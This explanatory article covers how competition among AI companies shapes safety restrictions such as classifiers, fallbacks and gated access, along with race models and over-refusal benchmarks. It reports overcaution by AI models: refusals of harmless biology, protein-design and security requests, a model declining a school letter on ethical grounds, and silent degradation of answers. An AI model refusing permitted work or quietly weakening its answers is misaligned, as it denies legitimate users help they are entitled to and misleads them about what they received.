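# Competitive pressure on AI companies' safety restrictions, and public criticism of those restrictions

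## What do AI companies restrict, and why do rivals care?

In the summer of 2026, people who asked the AI model Claude Fable 5 to interpret a routine lab result often got an answer from a weaker model. The question was harmless, but Anthropic, the American company that makes Fable 5, had set it to pass almost every biology question to the weaker model, as the company explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

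A restriction is any limit that a developer puts on a model's abilities, uses or users for safety reasons. All frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of ability, set such limits. Rivals present these restrictions as a weakness or a sales trick. Some commentators attack them as paternalism, censorship or a grab for power, while others think they are much too weak. These rivals and commentators are often talking about different restrictions.

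### The kinds of restriction

The broadest restriction is to hold a model back. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, partly held back an unreleased model called Astra from its own staff. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on August 7 that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The hold was short, and OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

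With gated access, which companies often call trusted access, a developer gives a model or an ability only to users it has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security organizations, and it still sells its strongest models through gated access. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can get it as Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has more restrictions. Gated access can also loosen restrictions for approved users. OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate questions, and in April 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for approved users. Digital Today reported that OpenAI was moving from limiting what a model does toward checking who uses it.

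Contract terms forbid certain uses without changing the model. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

Most restrictions that ordinary users encounter apply to individual requests. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and decides whether to block them. After a block, the user may get a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications currently send flagged security questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Programmers who build on Fable 5.2 directly have to set up the fallback themselves. OpenAI also trains the model itself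 to refuse, and it has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This kind of training can go too far and make a model habitually refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

A silent limit weakens an answer without notifying the user. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with one on requests about building frontier language models. After an outcry that Fortune (2026) covered, Anthropic promised within days to make the limit visible. Anthropic did announce its other fallbacks, which switch to a different model, but they could still be hard to notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log event and left it out of the answer text. Outside testers had to search the logs to find out which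 model they had been testing.

The narrowest restrictions concern content and personality: what a chatbot will write about sex or violence, how intimate it will get, and whose values it brings to a task. OpenAI sets stricter boundaries for users under 18. It is not always clear that such limits have to do with safety. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complains that a leading model would not help with a school's letter to prospective families because it objected to standardized tests on ethical grounds. If his account is fair, the refusal protected nobody, and it is no surprise that people who meet such refusals come to distrust the refusals that matter for safety.

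### The harms they are meant to prevent

Most of the recent restrictions are meant to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold.

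The fear in biology is that a model could help someone make a weapon. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic described a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialized protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. The same skill could help a person design a dangerous virus, so people in the field call it dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Much of biology is dual-use. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

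Dual-use requests look alike whoever sends them, so a classifier makes mistakes, and the developer has to choose which kind to prefer. Anthropic draws the boundary to catch clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a safety margin of requests that are very probably fine. A harmless request that a safeguard treats as dangerous, such as the lab result, is a false positive. A wider margin produces more false positives, and a narrower one lets more dangerous requests through, unless the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

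Some restrictions target a less direct harm, that AI development speeds up while safeguards lag behind. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, the practice of training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic argues that a competitor could obtain nearly the same abilities this way and release them without the protections. This safety reason is hard to separate from the commercial one, because a company would want to stop copying even if it were perfectly safe. Anthropic's terms of service also forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, a rule it calls standard in the industry. Zuckerberg rejects the restriction on distillation outright and defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe."

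Finally, chatbots might hurt some users directly. Axios reported growing evidence of risks to children and teenagers, which had united American politicians who agree on little else. Campaigners expected this to lead to laws requiring companies to test models before release, at least to check that they do not push people toward self-harm.

Nearly all of these protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can train it to refuse some requests, but users can undo this with further training, and no classifier screens its inputs or outputs unless the user installs one. The developer also can't recall the model after releasing it. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one in some dangerous skill, the restriction still protects the restricted model's developer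 from blame, but it no longer does much to stop a determined attacker.

### Why a restriction is a commercial matter

A customer who loses patience with one AI company's restrictions can switch to another company's model fairly easily, without settling for a much worse product. A business that builds on a model sends it text and gets text back, so switching may take little more than new settings and a round of testing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that some companies were already looking at cheaper models, and that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting." In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on one test of long programming tasks and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.5%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%.

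Leads are also short. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable." Anthropic wrote that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. A delay like that could erase a two-month lead. Anthropic instead released the model with a very broad classifier, which it refined afterwards. It said this was to benefit users in other fields, which may well be sincere, but it also had a commercial incentive to avoid the delay.

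When a restriction loses a company a customer, a rival sometimes takes the business almost immediately. Hours after the Defense Department turned against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics replied that its agreement still allowed a wide range of military uses. The dispute also pushed Claude to the top of Apple's download chart within days. So a restriction can win customers as well as lose them, at least when it is easy to explain and doesn't apply to the people downloading the app.

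The harder problem for a company that restricts its model is that a limit's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. Users see a notice when a fallback happens, and testers can measure the difference in performance. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. The two are versions of one model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Nobody can similarly count attacks that did not take place. Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem. This is fair evidence that the danger is small, but it is limited because one would also expect few problems if the obstacles had so far been high enough.

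Sales figures are limited evidence of how much a safety restriction hurts a company's business. Anthropic requires that users' prompts to Fable and its answers be stored for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, and some business customers dislike this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the company's share-offering documents, lists the storage rule among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. He also lists several unpopular Claude models and the strength of Astra, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months.

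### Where the companies stand

Anthropic sells its most capable general model to anyone but blocks most uses in security and biology, and it invites professionals to apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI.

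OpenAI says it aims to deploy frontier abilities "responsibly and broadly." In practice, its arrangement looks much like Anthropic's. The public gets GPT-6 Astra with trained refusals and monitoring. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced security functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It had earlier described the approach as safeguards that "rise with capability," with pathways for legitimate defenders.

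Meta promises to deliver superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, to everyone. In an essay, Mark Zuckerberg argues that individuals should face restrictions only "when truly required," and says he would give governments early versions of new models so that they can fix weak systems without delaying anyone's access. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta has returned to open-weight releases, starting with a small model, Muse Glimmer, and that a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 will follow. Meta is less of an outlier than the essay suggests. It also builds proprietary models that it charges for, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out, and it has given its board the power to approve safety criteria for releases.

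In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter against government limits on open-weight models. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Google and OpenAI signed days late, after people noticed they were missing, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic had never released an open-weight model at that point.

### Two different charges

Critics of restrictions tend to combine two complaints, and Zuckerberg's essay contains both. The first is that restrictions are a competitive disadvantage. He writes that any policy that slows American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. Not every restriction in this argument is a safety restriction. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported his attack on American "restrictions" that help "foreign labs," but that passage of the essay is about rules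 on training data. The second complaint is that restrictions are a moral failure. On this view, limits on what individuals can do with AI concentrate power in a few institutions, and the most dangerous course is for a company to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

If every developer adopted the same restriction on the same day, customers could not escape it by switching, so the competitive charge would mostly disappear and the moral charge would get worse. The competitive charge also depends on whether customers actually leave and whether rivals catch up. Anthropic accepts a good part of it. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a statement that it will not slow down on its own, and that the rest of the industry would have to slow down too. But agreement among companies has its own hazards. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI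 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit which alleges that these four companies, one of them Elon Musk's, coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

Some critics also suspect that the companies have commercial motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them. This suspicion fits awkwardly with the first charge, because restrictions that drive customers away would be an odd sales trick. Both could still be true, since a limit on a company's own product costs it money, while a law that puts the same limit on everybody may cost its cheaper rivals more. But then the suspicion is about laws, and does little to explain why a company would block its own paying customers'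 biology questions.

Critics who think the restrictions are too weak argue instead that it is wrong to build and release such models at all. In remarks published by Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for governments to pause advanced AI development. His colleague Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race. In his view, they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to have their voluntary promises written into law.

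## Why might competition push companies to loosen restrictions?

Suppose two labs sell similar models and both block the same kind of request. If both keep this restriction, each earns 50. If only one drops it, that lab takes customers worth 10 from the other; call this gain g. Dropping it also hurts both labs, because someone may use the looser model in an attack, and people may then distrust AI companies in general. Each time a lab drops the restriction, each lab loses 5; call this loss h. The table gives lab A's earnings first and lab B's second.

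| | B keeps the restriction | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restriction | 50, 50 | 35, 55 |
| A drops it | 55, 35 | 40, 40 |

If B keeps the restriction, A earns 50 by keeping it too and 50 + 10 − 5 = 55 by dropping it. If B drops the restriction, A earns 50 − 10 − 5 = 35 by keeping it. If A drops it too, A wins back its customers but adds to the harm, and earns 50 − 5 − 5 = 40. A therefore earns 5 more by dropping the restriction whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both labs drop it and earn 40 each, although they would each have earned 50 if both had kept it.

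Now add a penalty p that falls only on a lab that drops the restriction, such as a fine or the resignation of staff who cared about it. Whatever B does, A does better by dropping the restriction only if g > h + p. If B keeps the restriction, A earns 50 + g − h − p by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If B has dropped it, A earns 50 − 2h − p by dropping it and 50 − g − h by keeping it. With g at 10 and h at 5, any penalty above 5 makes keeping the restriction the better choice. Keeping it is also better when customers prefer the restricted product, because the lab that drops the restriction then loses business and g is negative. The dispute over military uses of Claude moved business in both directions, with OpenAI getting a government contract and Anthropic a rush of downloads.

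Under this rule, harm to the public matters only to the extent that it affects the labs. If each drop also did 1,000 worth of harm to outsiders, the labs would make the same choices. Competition that removes a restriction is only a problem if the restriction was preventing harm. If it blocked only harmless requests, h is zero, both labs drop it, both still earn 50, and their customers get a better product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) draws a comparison with a price war, which leaves every company worse off than if they had all held back but is mostly good for consumers.

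A lab also has more reason to drop a restriction when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller share of the resulting harm. Suppose that when one lab drops a restriction, the industry suffers 10 units of harm, split evenly among the labs. A lab that gains 3 units by dropping it would bear 5 units of harm if there were two labs but only 2 if there were five, so dropping it would be worthwhile only in the second case.

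### A race to be first

The best-known formal model of this worry is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

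A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A higher µ raises it, because cutting safety gains little when capability decides the race.

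Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" finds that safety is always highest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and calls this result surprising. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. When enmity between teams (e) is 1, a lead of 0.2 results in a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.6 results in 0.6.

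The headline results have exceptions. In the table, once enmity falls to 0.5, the danger is lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

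In every version of the model, the most capable team wins, as it would have if no team had cut precautions. The cuts add danger without changing who wins, just as the customers in the first example end up where they started.

This model describes a single, final race with no customers, courts or later rounds, and it fits some restrictions much better than others. It fits a lab that holds an AI model back for two months of testing, because the lab loses time and the teams compete on time. The first example in this section better describes a lab that adds a classifier to a finished AI model, because that lab loses some sales but its researchers can work on the next model at the same speed.

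### What happens with more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, the industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share them, a larger portion goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of doom rise.

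They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, whereas with fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained in an article by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The first example has a mild form of this, since lab A loses 5 through B's drop whatever A does, so that loss can't influence A's choice.

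*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case of this, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision and the players race however large the catastrophe is. That result depends on the winner taking everything, which is a strong assumption for a market where switching is easy and leads are short. In the first example, a lab's own contribution to the harm does not cancel out, and both labs would keep the restriction without any penalty if h were above 10.

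The direction of the result on the number of firms holds up fairly well under different assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the fixed pool and lets every lab keep its own computing power. In its baseline, two labs put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, three labs put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. This baseline assumes that the industry's total danger at any given research effort is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

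Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. His breakdown of why labs race is more useful. He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. Labs under a common rule accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while three racing labs require 8.3. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 arise because a delay gives rivals a better chance at the commercial prize. In the terms of the first example, g matters far more than a small h. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would put 50% into research, and he acknowledges that this choice largely determines the breakdown.

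In Gan's model, competition also reduces the benefit of more productive safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

The two papers differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everybody better off. In Gan's model with three labs, a small act of restraint slows the rivals if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and speeds them up if the prize is worth less. In his baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount. A large act of restraint still slows the rivals there, but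 only partly, so one lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is also limited because each firm chooses only once and cannot react when a rival speeds up. Speed and safety draw on the same resources in the model, which leaves little room for safety work that makes a product better to use. The policy results hold only in some environments. For instance, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

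### When companies hold back without being told to

Real companies watch each other and adjust, which can change the outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it grows more likely as the leader gets further ahead of safety research.

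If the danger is low, the two firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops at some distance beyond the safe level and waits, out of self-interest. At intermediate danger, both racing and restraint are stable, so of two industries with the same technology and profits, one could race while the other holds back. This is a real objection to the idea that competition must weaken every precaution, but it applies only to disasters that would ruin the companies themselves. Most of the harms that a classifier blocks, such as a break-in at another company, would leave the developer in business, and for those the low-danger case seems to fit better.

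Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, while Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about rivals can make it harder. The findings differ because Armstrong and his co-authors model a one-off race, in which a team that learns of a close rival has a reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's continuing game, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond at once, so the rival gains little by cheating. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a cheater can build a longer lead before anyone reacts. AI companies do use models internally before releasing them, so secrecy matters at least for promises to slow development, though a change to a public chatbot's refusals is much harder to hide.

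Competition can make companies release AI models too late as well as too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that choose between releasing a model now and testing it first. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market, which tempts both to release too soon. Some early releases happen only because each firm fears missing out if the other goes first. But an early release also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe, so a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, compared with what would maximize their joint profit. At still higher probabilities, neither firm would release early, with or without competition.

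Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask more directly when it is rational for a company to keep a restriction. Let t be the probability that the rival keeps its restriction. A company should keep its own if doing so has the higher expected payoff. In the first example, keeping the restriction is worth 50t + 35(1 − t), or 35 + 15t, and dropping it is worth 55t + 40(1 − t), or 40 + 15t. Dropping it is worth 5 more for every value of t, so in that example, trusting the rival more would not give the company a reason to keep its restriction.

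Trust starts to matter when the labs gain something extra by both keeping the restriction. Suppose that doing so prevents a clumsy law, and each lab earns 60 instead of 50. Keeping the restriction is now worth 35 + 25t, which makes it the better choice when t is above one half. With the same payoffs, two labs will therefore both keep the restriction if they trust each other and both drop it if they don't.

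Askell and her co-authors argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by defecting alone, and lose a lot if all defect. The usual pressures for product safety work by changing these gains and losses. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make a drug company pay for more of the harm it does. These forces were weaker for AI in 2019, partly because buyers could hardly judge how safe a model was.

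They acknowledge that their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they cite research in which latecomers often do better. They also acknowledge that it leaves out how companies can cooperate partially, cut corners unintentionally, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. The one-off game is also probably too pessimistic, since companies that interact repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence.

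### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also make companies more careful. A company that sells a leading model and is visibly careful sets a standard, and its rivals have to match it or explain why they don't. In the terms of the first example, this standard creates a p for every company that falls short of it. It may also make g negative if customers learn to ask for the safer product.

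Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, its name for a safety framework that sets out which model abilities trigger which safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies all followed within a few months. He also said that, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race.

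The delay shows that a company will sometimes give up a commercial advantage to be cautious. It is poor evidence for a race to the top, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway and took the market that Anthropic had left open. The safety frameworks are a better example, but *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The essay accepts that competition can make some companies safer, but objects that a danger may come from the least careful developer, which may not improve under that pressure.

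A company can also publish a safety framework without losing customers, and rivals that published theirs soon after Anthropic may have been responding to governments or their own staff. Showing that they followed Anthropic would require an example of a rival copying a safety measure that reduced its revenue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

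Anthropic has since moved toward the more pessimistic view. In 2026 it gave up its promise to pause development when its safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." This matches the outcome in a simple race model where one lab relaxes its safeguards and the other is worse off for keeping them. Anthropic's policy also includes a reason missing from that model, that a careful developer that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In an essay that year, Amodei wrote that the time had come for "more serious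 and binding regulation of AI." He may still think that setting a good example helps, but he no longer relies on that alone.

### Telling the explanations apart

These arguments are all consistent with the rule that dropping a restriction benefits a company when g > h + p. They differ on how large g is and on whether companies can raise p or build trust by themselves. A company loosening a restriction after a rival's release therefore does little to show which argument is right.

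A company's false positives can fall because it dropped a restriction or because its classifier became more accurate. Race models predict that dangerous requests will get through more often after a competitor gains ground. Outsiders can't check this if the company publishes only the fall in false positives, because they would need both the false positive rate and the rate at which dangerous requests get through, before and after the change.

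In a race to the top, a company would copy a rival's limit even though it lost customers by doing so and no law yet required it, and would keep the limit after the rival had relaxed its own. If companies drop limits because they don't trust their rivals to keep theirs, they should restore them once they can verify that the others have done so. In the first example they would not, because a company there gains by dropping its limits even if its rival is certain to keep them.

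The size of a company's lead can also help show whether competition affects its restrictions. In a model of an AI race by Armstrong and his co-authors, when capabilities are public, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. A company with a long lead and heavy restrictions would fit this model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the most capable model is the most dangerous and needs the most restrictions. A better test is whether a company loosens its restrictions when its lead shrinks but its own model stays the same, since the danger of its model can't then be the reason. Even so, dropping a restriction may be sensible if a rival already sells the same ability without one. The clearest sign of competitive pressure would be a company loosening a restriction that the rival catching up still has.

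## What do restrictions cost legitimate users, and do customers leave?

How much a company gains by dropping a restriction depends on how many legitimate users the restriction stops and whether those users then go elsewhere. Even with a very good classifier, most of the users stopped are legitimate, because legitimate users far outnumber malicious ones.

### Why most blocked sessions are harmless

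Suppose 100 of a million sessions with a model are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 sessions it stops are harmless. The classifier is wrong about only 1% of sessions, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

Catching the one harmful session that got through would hardly change this. Lowering the rate of false positives changes it a lot:

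| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Harmless sessions stopped | Harmful sessions stopped | Harmful share of all stopped sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The table assumes that the classifier still catches 99% of harmful sessions, but a looser setting would catch fewer. Suppose a looser setting wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions but catches 90 harmful ones instead of 99. It spares about 9,000 harmless sessions and lets 9 more harmful ones through, so it is better if missing a harmful session is less than 1,000 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The looser setting is clearly better for crude jokes and clearly worse for help with a biological weapon. Much of the dispute over hacking requests is about where they fall between these two cases.

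A classifier's false positives disrupt long tasks more than short ones. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests, and its errors are independent, a job that takes 50 requests has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once. Real errors cluster, so the chance is probably lower for most jobs and much higher for a few.

An average false-positive rate also hides which users are flagged most. Suppose biologists account for 10,000 of the roughly one million harmless sessions, and the classifier wrongly flags 60% of theirs, or 6,000. If everyone else gets the other 3,999 false positives, their rate is only 0.4%, and most of them would not see why the biologists were complaining. The company could still truthfully report an average of 1%.

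Security work has the same problem, because both fixing a flaw and exploiting it start with finding it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to his own product. It found an oversight that one line of code would fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He could apply for an exemption, but he objected that this meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval. He adds that criminals just use open-weight models with the refusals removed. This is one angry user's account, but it shows a burden that a count of blocked requests doesn't measure. Gated access relies less on the classifier and more on paperwork from the customer, which may be harder for a small firm than a large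 one.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Testers usually write requests that look dangerous but are harmless, send them to a model, and count the refusals. The first dedicated test, XSTest, used 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench later used 80,000 and found that, among 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

Current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest, the older test, but they still refuse many in FalseReject, a newer one. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran the public test sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest, or one to seven of its 250 prompts, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject. The measured rate of over-refusal therefore depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. Test writers also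 decide which prompts count as harmless, and a developer might dispute some of those decisions.

General tests are a poor guide to refusals in any one profession. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to requests for protein design, a routine part of drug research. They wrote three versions of each of 47 tasks. In one task, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. The wording stays nearly the same across versions, so a difference in refusals mostly reflects the target. They gave each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026. The table shows how often six of the models refused.

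| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Controlled pathogen or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Weidener and his co-authors prefer a measure that subtracts a model's refusal rate for human proteins from its refusal rate for controlled targets. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, does best with 0.787, while Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.234. The measure favors models that refuse prompts about controlled targets, because it counts every such refusal as a success. Those prompts still describe legitimate research, and researchers have to study toxins to develop treatments for people exposed to them.

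A separate set of 15 prompts asked outright for something harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and every other model in the table refused all of them. So a model can refuse openly malicious requests without turning away most drug researchers. The 15 prompts don't test whether a model can refuse malicious requests disguised as drug research, which is harder.

Refusals on human proteins more than doubled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of controlled targets, so the increase added no protection on this test, though it may have stopped other requests that the test does not include. Anthropic tightened this restriction while several rivals refused far less.

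One refusal can stop a researcher's whole chain of automated design steps. Weidener and his co-authors work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves, so they had a reason to look for the problem. They also tested through the programming interfaces, so somebody using a chat app might get different results. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model can moderate content differently on its website and through its programming interface.

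### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in 2025. It had been training models to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer fully or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this fails. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when asked in dry technical language for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when asked for the same details more bluntly. The model's response depended on the tone of the question, which a patient attacker can change.

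The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, judges the answer instead. In training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is s × h. In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer with s = 0 and h = 1 gets a reward of 0, a bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 gets 0.1, and a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details, with s = 1 and h = 0.6, gets 0.6. Training therefore steers the model toward the general explanation. A refusal can also score higher on helpfulness if it gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative.

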